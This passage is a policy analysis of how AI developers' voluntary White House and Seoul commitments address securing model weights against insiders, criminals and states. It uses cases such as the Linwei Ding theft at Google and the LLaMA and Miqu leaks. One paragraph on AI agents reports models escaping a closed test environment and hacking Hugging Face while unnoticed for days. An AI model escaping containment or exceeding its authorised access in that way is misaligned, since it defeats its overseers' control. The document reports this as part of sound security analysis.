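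The researchers at CNAS were more worried about states. Drexel told the companies to expect "elaborate attempts at technology theft", of a kind that had succeeded against high-security sites before. In RAND's later terms, he was describing OC4 or OC5. But he did not argue that the companies had promised to be ready for such attempts.

Fist gave both a commercial and a public reason to guard weights. Money was at stake, and he thought the commitments implied that weights need protection if a model has dangerous capabilities. He also wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept each promise. He saw "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing enough to reduce the main risks, especially in security. He seems to have had in mind cases like Cedar's employee with the access records.

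Neither of the administration's public remarks that WilmerHale quotes concerns who might steal weights. Biden spoke in general terms about threats from emerging technologies. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for experts and for the authority to hold companies accountable, to "hardwire these actions". Zients's remark suggests that the White House saw the July promises as a stopgap, which makes it less surprising that the drafters left the security standard loose.

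### Two government texts from October 2023

Three months later, the British government's guidance for AI companies went further by mentioning hostile states, and Biden's executive order on AI did so by calling for companies to describe their defences to the government. These texts show what other wording was possible in 2023, but they are weak evidence of what the July drafters meant, since a government can put things into its own guidance or orders that companies might refuse to promise.

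The UK Government published its guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on 27 October. Several companies published their safety policies the same day at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The guidance has a chapter on security controls that covers model weights. Officials advised companies to identify the threats they face, which "may include terrorism or hostile state threats", and warned that attackers find it attractive to recruit insiders.

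The British guidance says companies should work out how misuse of a model would affect "wider society" as well as their own organisation. It also warns that just possessing some models may be dangerous, because the developer may be unable to keep a bad actor from obtaining the weights. A company might therefore need better security before its own staff start using a model. The White House text links danger to security only through the word "appropriately", if at all.

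The guidance also suggests that companies may need to describe their cybersecurity measures directly to security agencies, which could then spot risks more easily. An intelligence agency knows more than most companies about how its foreign counterparts operate, so its opinion of Cedar's arrangements would be useful.

Even so, the British officials did not set a minimum. Their voluntary guidance asked companies to consider what assets such as models are worth "to their organisation" and to protect them "as appropriate". Cedar could list "hostile states" as a threat, decide that it couldn't afford to do much about them, and claim to have followed the advice. It would at least have had to consider the threat and record its assessment in a risk register.

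Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) three days after the British guidance appeared. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. It required the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly applicable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

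Developers would have to report to the government, on an ongoing basis, who owned and possessed the weights of such models and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Until the Secretary settled on a technical definition, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order set no level of security for model weights and named no attacker who might steal them. The phrase "sophisticated threats" appears in the clause under which companies report how they protect the integrity of training, which is mainly about sabotage, such as tampering with a model while it is learning. The drafters used the term "foreign malicious cyber actors" in provisions on foreigners who rent American computing power, and could have used it for people who steal weights.

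If the order had applied to Birch and Cedar, both would have had to describe their defences to the Commerce Department. Officials would have learned about Birch's twenty investigators and Cedar's one employee and could have pressed Cedar to do better, but Cedar's legal duty would have been only to report. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he removed the presidential instruction behind that duty. The July promise, which set a standard relative to each company, did not change.

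## What the insider-threat clause asked for

The White House text sets two duties aimed at insiders: limiting access to the weights and running a "robust" detection programme. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could steal or leak the weights. Detection covers the people who still have access, since a company can't know in advance which of them to distrust.

### Limiting access

A company that wants to limit access starts with a list of the people and programs that can read the files that store the model weights. Someone approves each addition and removes people when they change teams or leave. The list has to include the administrators of the storage system and its backups, because they can often read files from projects they don't belong to. A careful company also separates using a model from copying it, so that someone who only tests an unreleased model's answers can send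 it questions over an internal chat service without having access to the file.

Many researchers and engineers need access to the weights themselves. Engineers training a model save copies of the weights as they go and reload one when a chip fails. Other teams train the model further so that it follows instructions, or compress the weights so that they run on fewer chips. Researchers who study how a model works inside have to read the weights directly, and some safety testers retrain a model to see how easily a thief could remove its refusals. The White House wording therefore excludes sales staff but could still allow access to several hundred people at a large developer.

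Shortening the list further takes engineering work and slows research. A company can keep the weights on guarded servers and let researchers run their experiments there, but then it has to build tools for each kind of experiment. Researchers may wait days for approval to try a new idea, and some of the delayed work is safety research. The company bears these burdens every week but sees no benefit unless it catches someone. It also decides for itself what access each job requires, so a company in a hurry has a reason to grant access generously.

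The number of people who can copy the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. If 500 people can copy them, the chance that at least one tries is about 22% a year. If only 25 can, it is about 1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently. An intelligence service would look for the most vulnerable person with access, but wider access gives it more people to choose from.

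### Detecting misuse

Detection begins with logs of who opened which files and where the files went. Software compares the logs with normal behaviour and flags exceptions, such as an engineer suddenly copying far more than usual or sending files to a private account. Analysts then review the flagged events, most of which are harmless. For the rest, investigators question the employee, examine their laptop and suspend access if necessary.

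Google had a system for detecting insider threats, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, an engineer accused of stealing the company's trade secrets. Google logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also collected door-badge records, login addresses and two-factor authentication logs in one database, which automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity. The system would raise an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

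Neither access limits nor a detection programme makes the other unnecessary. If an alert comes an hour after someone uploads the weights, the company learns of the theft but can't retrieve the copy. Access limits don't stop a thief who has authorised access.

In the example with 500 people, a programme that stopped half of all attempts in time would cut the yearly chance of a theft from about 22% to about 12%. With 25 people, the chance would fall from about 1.2% to about 0.6%. A short list also makes detection easier, because analysts can review every copy that 25 people make.

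### Who counts as an insider

The White House text doesn't define "insider threat". At least five kinds of people could cause a loss of weights through someone's authorised access, and the two duties affect them differently.

| Who | What limiting access does | What detection does |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who wants money or a better job | Stops anyone who is not on the list | Can notice unusual copying, especially near a resignation |
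| An employee whom a state has recruited or coerced | Leaves the state fewer people to approach | Works less well if the state has taught the employee to copy slowly |
| A careless employee | Leaves fewer people who can make a costly mistake | Can find a stray copy or an exposed password, perhaps before anyone uses it |
| A leaker acting on principle | Stops anyone who is not on the list | May find no debts, job search or foreign contacts to raise suspicion |
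| An outsider with stolen credentials | Leaves fewer passwords worth stealing | Can notice a login from a strange place or device |

An employee who steals is the clearest case of an insider threat, and the comparison with trade secrets suggests that the drafters had thieves in mind. The programme also has to look for employees who work for a foreign state, since they are insiders.

The clause also covers careless releases, since a release can be "unsanctioned" without anyone intending it. An employee who publishes weights because they believe everyone should have them is covered too, because the company didn't approve the release. The clause doesn't cover an employee who takes no weights but tells a regulator that the company guards them badly. Using the detection programme to find such employees would go beyond what the company promised the White House.

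The White House text mentions cybersecurity alongside insider threats, so it hardly matters for the promise that an outsider with a stolen password isn't strictly an insider. In practice, the same logs serve for both cases, because at first the company sees only unusual activity on an employee's account.

### LLaMA and Mistral's leaked model

Two well-known leaks of model weights happened after developers had given the files to people outside their companies. In February 2023, Meta announced the first of its LLaMA large language models. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, until someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days of the announcement.

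On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how little it had apparently done to protect it (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what safeguards it had used. Their letter does not identify the leaker, who could have been a believer in open software, a careless researcher or someone using a researcher's account.

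LLaMA's weights leaked more than four months before the White House commitments, which would not have covered the model anyway because it was weaker than GPT-4. Meta could also have argued that the weights were no longer "unreleased" once it had sent them to outside researchers.

If we set aside these limits on scope, the access duty might have prevented the leak, but only on a strict reading. University researchers have no job at Meta, so a strict reading would have barred Meta from sending them the weights. On a looser reading, their job is to study language models and they need the weights to do it, so Meta could have sent them out as it did. The senators suggested letting researchers use the model through an API or in a restricted environment provided by Meta instead. A detection programme inside Meta would have been almost useless, because it could not have monitored what researchers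 did with files on their own computers.

Mistral AI lost control of a model in a similar way in January 2024. A model called "Miqu" appeared online, and users speculated that Mistral had leaked it covertly as a kind of launch, VentureBeat reported. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. His statement, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and "distributed quite openly". The leaked version was quantised, which shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer digits. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model.

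Mistral had promised nothing when the leak happened. It signed only the Seoul text, almost four months later. That text leaves out the access and detection duties, so a similar leak today would not clearly breach either duty.

If Mistral had accepted both duties, its monitoring would still have missed an employee at another company. The access limit would have helped if Mistral had applied it to customers and offered them the model only as an online service. A watermark is useful after a leak, particularly if each customer receives a different one, but it can't undo the leak. Mensch's remark about open distribution suggests that Mistral did not consider this model worth guarding closely.

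### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's case is a better test of detection because he was a Google employee and prosecutors have described in court how he avoided notice. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. During that time he accepted a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that link thousands of them, but did not contain model weights.

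On paper, Google was already doing both things the White House would later ask for. The indictment states that only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets could see them. Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction didn't stop him. But at trial, his lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

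Both sides had a motive for describing Google's security as they did, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury convicted Ding, so it evidently accepted that Google had done this for at least some of the documents. Reasonable measures are a legal minimum, so the verdict doesn't show that the access limits were tight.

Google's monitoring missed the uploads for a year. The Wire China reported testimony from Google's security staff explaining why. Ding pasted text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton, one of the investigators, said this removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. The company also had an enormous amount of data to examine. One system recorded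 about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one in every 10,000 of the six million daily events would produce 600 false alarms a day. If each analyst could clear 30 a day, keeping up would take 20 analysts. Ding's first batches of uploads came about a month apart, so they would have been easy to miss among the false alarms.

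Some of Google's other failures are harder to excuse. The indictment gives a mismatch between the locations of an employee's badge swipe and login as an example of what the system could catch. Yet while Ding was in China in late 2023, an intern swiped his badge at the office for him, and Google did not notice that his laptop was abroad.

Google did notice when Ding uploaded another 66 files in early December 2023. Some contained information about employees, and security staff suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him in China on 8 December. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case.

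At the end of December someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Its investigators then went back through his activity and found the earlier uploads. Google had already recorded this evidence, but nobody had looked at it, even after the earlier alert that month. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". He was judging with hindsight, but searching a suspect's past uploads seems an obvious step before accepting his word.

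A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, but not the trade-secret ones, for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

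On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months understated the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

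The ruling shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employee is stealing for himself or for a state. Ding applied for a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and named state-owned companies among his prospective customers, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone. A detection programme only has to detect that confidential files are going to a private account, whomever the employee is working for.

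Ding finished the main series of uploads more than two months before Google made its promise in July 2023. The December upload came afterwards, but the promise covered only weights, so Google did not break it. The case is still awkward for the clause's trade-secret standard, because Google's AI chip designs must be among its most valuable secrets. If Google had guarded its weights the same way, it could have claimed to meet that standard even though its programme took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. Critics could reply that such a programme was not "robust".

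Weights would probably have been harder to take by Ding's method. Nobody can paste a 200-gigabyte file into a notes app, and an upload of that size to a private account should stand out even among six million events. But a thief could compress the weights or send them out in small pieces over several months. AI companies also routinely move large files between their own servers, so a copy may not look suspicious until it leaves the company's network.

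### The breach of OpenAI's messaging system

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an employee forum. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) cites two people familiar with the incident, who said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not inform the FBI, Fortune (2024) reported. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024.

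OpenAI believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at the company, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

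The breach happened before the White House commitments, and complying with both insider duties would not necessarily have prevented it. Limiting who can access the weights does not protect a forum where staff discuss their work. A detection programme might have caught the intruder if it also covered the messaging system and the intruder had logged in as an employee. It might have missed an intruder who exploited a software flaw, since that activity might not have looked like an employee's.

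The intruder apparently could not reach the weights this time, but stolen employee conversations can help with a later attack because they may mention who runs a storage system or how a colleague gets into it. The third commitment also doesn't require signatories to report a breach. If someone stole a signatory's weights, the company could tell only its staff, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach, without breaking that commitment.

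### AI agents

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also have access to a developer's systems. The White House text limits access to "those whose job function requires it", which in 2023 plainly meant people. The drafters had considered models that copy themselves, since the first commitment includes testing for the ability to "self-replicate", but they did not connect this with guarding the weights. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and how the company did not realise for several days. Those models were more like intruders than insiders, because nobody had authorised them to enter the systems they attacked, and the newsletter does not report that they took any weights. An agent that writes code with an employee's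 permissions is much closer to an insider, because it can copy the same files as the employee, and an unapproved copy would be an unsanctioned release whoever made it. The sensible reading is that a company should put such agents on its access list and monitor them as it monitors staff, but a company that did neither could point out that the text never mentions them.

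## How the Seoul text tied security to risk thresholds

The Seoul companies promised twice to secure unreleased weights. In their list of best practices, they repeated the White House heading about investing in safeguards, which applies to every frontier model regardless of its risk. In paragraph III, they gave "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of how to keep a model's risk below a threshold. The security a company needs under that paragraph depends on how dangerous its model is and who might steal it.

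The best-practice promise gives a company little to measure itself against. The Seoul text omits the White House's explanatory paragraph, so it lacks even the comparison with trade secrets. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promise to implement "current" best practices, which suggests they must improve their defences as the industry does. But the text doesn't specify whose practice is best, so a company could point to a competitor with equally weak security.

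Paragraph III looks even weaker on its own. The companies promise only to "articulate" how they will choose and apply their safety measures, and the paragraph lists security for model weights only as an example, so a company that kept the risk down in another way would not break the promise. The paragraph matters because of paragraph IV, where the companies promise to continue with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If the possibility of the weights being stolen raises the risk above that threshold, the company has to improve its security, find another remedy or stop.

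### The procedure in paragraphs I to V

Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and "foreseeable use and misuse". Risks involving weapons are hard to assess. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, lists questions such an assessment would ideally answer, including which kinds of people AI could help, by how much, and whether those people could be prevented from stealing the weights.

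Paragraph II requires the company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The company must also monitor how close each model comes to these thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. According to an endnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The same note lets companies define thresholds in several ways. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two of them. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, American aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. It is easier to test, but it leaves out other factors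 in the risk, such as how many people want to do harm and whether they can get hold of the model. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Paragraph III concerns the choice of safety measures. It mentions security controls and "modifying system behaviours", for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such training can't replace security, because someone who steals the weights can undo it. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would be a better substitute, since a thief would then get less. But methods for making a trained model forget things are not yet well established, according to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024).

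Under paragraph IV, the company judges the risk that remains with these measures in place. If it can't keep that risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under paragraph V, it keeps checking whether its measures are adequate and adds more when they aren't. This is important for security because hackers find new methods, and measures that prevented theft last year may no longer be enough.

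### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company called Dogwood has nearly finished training a model that is very good at biology. In tests with harmless substitutes, volunteers with a science degree get much further with the hardest steps of making a biological weapon when the model advises them. Under the risk threshold Dogwood has set itself, the model may add at most 100 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people or more.

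A customer could trick the online service into helping with an attack. A criminal group could steal the weights, remove the model's refusals and sell copies, one of which might reach someone planning an attack. A foreign state could also steal the weights, then use them in a weapons programme, pass them to an armed group or lose control of its copy.

Dogwood estimates the risk from theft by multiplying the chance that someone steals the weights in a given year by the chance that the theft leads to an attack. It puts the chance of an attack at 4% if a criminal group steals the weights, because the group would sell them to anyone, and at 1% if a state does, because the state would guard its copy. With ordinary commercial security, Dogwood thinks criminals have a 5% chance of stealing the weights each year and a state has a 20% chance. Better security would cut these chances to 0.5% and 15%,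 and the best available security would cut them to 0.1% and 3%. All these figures are invented.

| Security for the weights | Misuse of the online service | Theft by criminals | Theft by a state | Total | Total if Dogwood ignores states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial security | 20 | 200 | 200 | 420 | 220 |
| Stops most criminal groups | 20 | 20 | 150 | 190 | 40 |
| Stops most attacks by states | 20 | 4 | 30 | 54 | 24 |

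*Added yearly chance of an attack, per 100,000. Dogwood's threshold is 100.*

Ordinary security leaves the risk above the threshold whichever attackers Dogwood counts. If Dogwood counts only criminals, it can launch the model with security that stops most criminal groups, which leaves a risk of 40. If it also counts states, the same security leaves a risk of 190, almost twice the threshold. Dogwood then has to pay for defences against intelligence services, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, or abandon the model.

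The figure for states depends heavily on Dogwood's guess that 1% of their thefts would lead to an attack. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners, so most of the danger comes from copies that escape. If Dogwood lowered its guess to 0.1%, security that stops most criminals would leave a total risk of 55, and Dogwood could launch without planning for intelligence services. If the model helped experts design new pathogens, it would be much more useful to a state's weapons programme, and Dogwood would have to raise its guess.

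Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, makes a similar distinction. He is policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, he thinks the developer needs strong assurances that nobody can steal the weights and train the model to stop refusing. For more advanced weapons capabilities, the developer might need security that could keep out a state.

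Most frameworks use rules triggered by a capability instead of a calculation like Dogwood's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards chosen in advance. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, gives the example of a model that could advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his example, the developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

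A rule like this avoids guessing at percentages, but the company writing it still chooses which attackers to count. Karnofsky mentions only terrorists in his example. Dogwood would also have to keep out criminals who might sell the weights to terrorists, but it would have to keep out a state only if terrorists could get a copy from that state. Elsewhere in the paper, Karnofsky describes security that resists even foreign intelligence services as a major goal of if-then commitments.

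His rule would also bar a developer without adequate security from storing a dangerous model, whereas paragraph IV of the Seoul text covers only developing and deploying one. That gap matters if Dogwood discovers the danger after training. Cancelling the launch would remove the risk of 20 in 100,000 from the online service, but with ordinary security the risk of 400 in 100,000 from theft would remain, because the weights would still be on Dogwood's servers. Under his rule, Dogwood would have to delete them or move them somewhere much safer.

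It is better to improve security before the model becomes dangerous. Paragraph II supports this because it calls for companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. Karnofsky suggests leaving a safety margin, so that companies must add the extra security when tests show a model approaching the danger point.

### Whether companies have to count states

The Seoul procedure gives a better reason to plan for state-backed attackers than the White House text does. Under the 2023 wording, a company could compare its weights with its other secrets and ignore harm to the public. Paragraph IV focuses on the risk that remains, and a stolen model can be just as dangerous when the thief works for a government. State theft is also plainly foreseeable misuse, and the British guidance of October 2023 had already mentioned hostile states.

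On this argument, if a company finds that a state stealing its model would push the risk over the threshold, it has to defend against states, whatever the cost. If it can't, paragraph IV requires it not to develop or deploy the model.

However, each company sets its own threshold. If Dogwood had chosen 200 in 100,000 instead of 100, security against criminals would have been enough even with states included. Dogwood could also have defined the harm more narrowly. The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which lists helping "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. If Dogwood counted only attacks by such groups, it could ignore a foreign weapons programme's own use of its model, but not the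 risk of a copy leaking from that programme to those groups.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify risk thresholds, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. Almost two years later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

Companies also make the risk estimates themselves. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Dogwood's managers would know that changing one uncertain figure from 1% to 0.1% could save them years of security work. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but under the Seoul text governments only advise.

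The Seoul text doesn't define "robust", so the word adds little. Magic uses the same phrase, "robust security controls", in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that framework 0% on whether its risk thresholds come with numerical security thresholds. For a company that follows the whole Seoul procedure, the vagueness of "robust" matters less than it does in the White House text, because security is robust enough if it keeps the risk below the threshold. However, the reliability of this test depends on the quality of the company's list of attackers.

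A company may prefer to leave states off that list, because stopping them may be impossible. Painter says people still debate whether a company can keep out a determined state, or for how long. Even weaker security can be a heavy burden for a small developer. One person told him that a 30-person company might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security to meet the proposed requirements.

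The difficulty of preventing a theft is a poor reason to leave it out of the risk estimate. That difficulty affects what the company can do about the risk, and paragraph IV already covers the case where a company can't do enough. A company has a better argument if a theft would add little danger, for example because anyone can already download an equally capable model. Painter reports that many people have asked about this since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its models. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. The Seoul text has no such clause, but a company could get much the same result by setting its threshold, as Dogwood did, in terms of the risk its model adds.

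The signatories have made different choices. xAI's framework describes security sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor", according to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a compilation of company frameworks. That standard leaves out intelligence services. This isn't clearly a breach of the Seoul text, since xAI could argue that state theft would not take its models over its own threshold, but a company should base that conclusion on an estimate of the risk. The text is more convincingly read as requiring a company to consider state theft wherever such theft could do severe harm, while allowing it to decide, rightly or wrongly, that it doesn't need to defend against it.

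### Home governments

The procedure also involves each company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. This would be the government of the United States for OpenAI, France for Mistral AI, China for Zhipu.ai, and the United Arab Emirates for G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. A company should take its home government's evaluations into account as appropriate, and may consult it on thresholds. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined.

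These governments don't agree on which states are hostile. American officials would probably warn OpenAI about Chinese intelligence, and Chinese officials might warn Zhipu.ai about American intelligence. So two companies could set the same threshold for biological weapons but guard against theft by different states. This may not weaken their security, because defences that stop one highly capable intelligence service should hinder another.

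A harder case is a home government that wants the weights for itself. A company is unlikely to list the government that advises it as a possible thief, and that government could instead buy a copy or order the company to hand one over. Security controls are meant to stop unauthorised access, so they would not prevent this. The government could still misuse its copy or lose control of it, and the company would have to include that danger to estimate the risk properly. The problem can arise in any country, including the United States.

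The reference to international agreements gives the companies some common ground on biological weapons. The United States, China and the United Arab Emirates are all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or acquire biological weapons, so none of their companies could easily argue that its home government considers them tolerable. But the convention doesn't help companies decide how well to guard a model or which thieves to plan for.

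The ministerial statement is more specific about AI, but it isn't a treaty. The United Arab Emirates signed it, so G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute can cite their own government's view that helping non-state groups make biological weapons could be a severe risk. China took part in the summit, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory, so Zhipu.ai can't cite the statement as Beijing's view.

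G42 counts states among the possible thieves of its model weights. At the second of its four security levels, as METR quotes them, a malicious organisation should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, even if it is state-sponsored. The third and fourth levels have to resist concerted attempts at theft that have support from state programmes. The wording doesn't single out any country or exempt the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based.

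The Technology Innovation Institute promised in Seoul to open-source its language models, so thresholds matter to it mainly when it decides whether to publish a model. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the institute would have to decide whether publishing the weights would raise the risk above its threshold. If so, paragraph IV would require it to keep the weights private. Karnofsky sees a case for a rule against publishing such a model, but adds that published models have large benefits to weigh against the risk.

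Zhipu.ai's position is harder to judge because neither it nor the other two Chinese signatories had published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared. Outsiders therefore had no framework showing which attackers Zhipu.ai considered or whether Chinese officials had advised it.

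## How the signatories read the security promise

The White House text left each company to decide how well to guard its model weights, so the companies' own accounts are the best evidence of what they thought they had promised. Anthropic treated protecting weights as a matter of national security. OpenAI called weights intellectual property and gave the most detail on who can access them. Microsoft's account was similar. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud computing, so their security statements may concern their customers' data more than their own weights. Meta publishes many of its weights and Salesforce mainly sells business software, so either could argue that the promise hardly applied to it.

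### A matter of national security

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) appeared on 25 July, four days after the White House announcement. The post doesn't mention the commitments, but it addresses the same subject as the third one and calls for much more. Anthropic argued that advanced AI could upend economic and security relations between countries, so developers had to secure their models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". By that standard, guarding model weights as well as an ordinary business guards its trade secrets isn't enough.

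Anthropic wanted developers and government agencies to work together as closely as they do in critical infrastructure such as finance, to help companies defend themselves against "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". The phrase could include a rich criminal group, and the post doesn't accuse any country, but its argument about rivalry between states would make little sense without their intelligence services. Anthropic also mentioned insiders, and it wanted to protect the research behind the models as well as the weights.

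Anthropic's main proposal was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to the important systems. An engineer who needs to use one asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system that developers use to train, store or run frontier models. It said that large technology companies already worked this way and that small AI developers could too.

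An engineer who has agreed to sell the weights could ask for four hours' access to repair a crashed training run. If the run really has crashed, the colleague who must approve the request will probably agree, and the engineer can copy the weights during those four hours unless something else prevents it. The post describes approval only for access, not for copying. Two-party control still makes theft harder, because a stolen password is no longer enough and each request involves a second person who may become suspicious.

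The other measures were two existing standards for writing software securely, the Secure Software Development Framework and the Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Together they create a chain of custody that lets a company trace a model in use back to whoever built it. This is most useful against tampering, such as an attacker slipping altered code into the training software, and does little to stop an employee from copying a file.

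These measures are modest given the attackers Anthropic had in mind. RAND recommends approval by more than one person starting at SL3, which is below the level needed to stop most intelligence services. Anthropic said it was still putting the measures in place and would need stronger ones as its models improved. The post is therefore good evidence of which attackers Anthropic thought developers should plan for, but weak evidence of which ones it could stop in July 2023.

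Anthropic gave the British government the same answer that autumn. Many leading companies had already committed in July to six of the nine practices in the UK Government's guidance for the November 2023 summit, so the policies companies published for the summit gave them a second chance to explain their White House promises. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* is a few sentences long and refers readers to the July post for details. British officials had raised hostile states and the recruitment of insiders, but Anthropic added nothing about either.

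OpenAI came close to the same reading in May 2024. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) cites the security commitments the company made to the White House as part of its security programme. OpenAI wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI technology and that it defended against them every day. That description fits an intelligence service, although OpenAI didn't name one.

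The post explains why weights are harder to protect than some other valuable files. Cryptocurrency owners can keep their keys on a device that never connects to the internet, but weights are useful mainly on servers that customers and researchers can reach, and the company has to decrypt them before a model can run.

OpenAI proposed six kinds of measures. The most technical would change the chips so that weights stayed encrypted until they reached a chip with the right cryptographic identity. A thief who copied the file from storage would get only scrambled data. OpenAI also wanted data centres to ban staff from carrying storage devices in or out, and it was interested in remote switches that could wipe the data if someone broke in. It wanted networks that kept the most sensitive work off the internet, but it was wary of the word "airgap" because AI services need some network connection.

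It also wanted protection from its own suppliers. Engineers at a cloud company and technicians in a data centre should not be able to read the weights, and neither should an adversary who had recruited them. This view of insiders is broader than the White House text clearly requires, since that text doesn't specify whose employees count as insiders.

Most of this was still a goal. OpenAI wrote that the measures would need research and investment, and that the encryption technology for AI chips was at an early stage. RAND placed that technology at SL4, so OpenAI was describing what it might take to stop a state and didn't claim it could do so yet.

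### Intellectual property and access control

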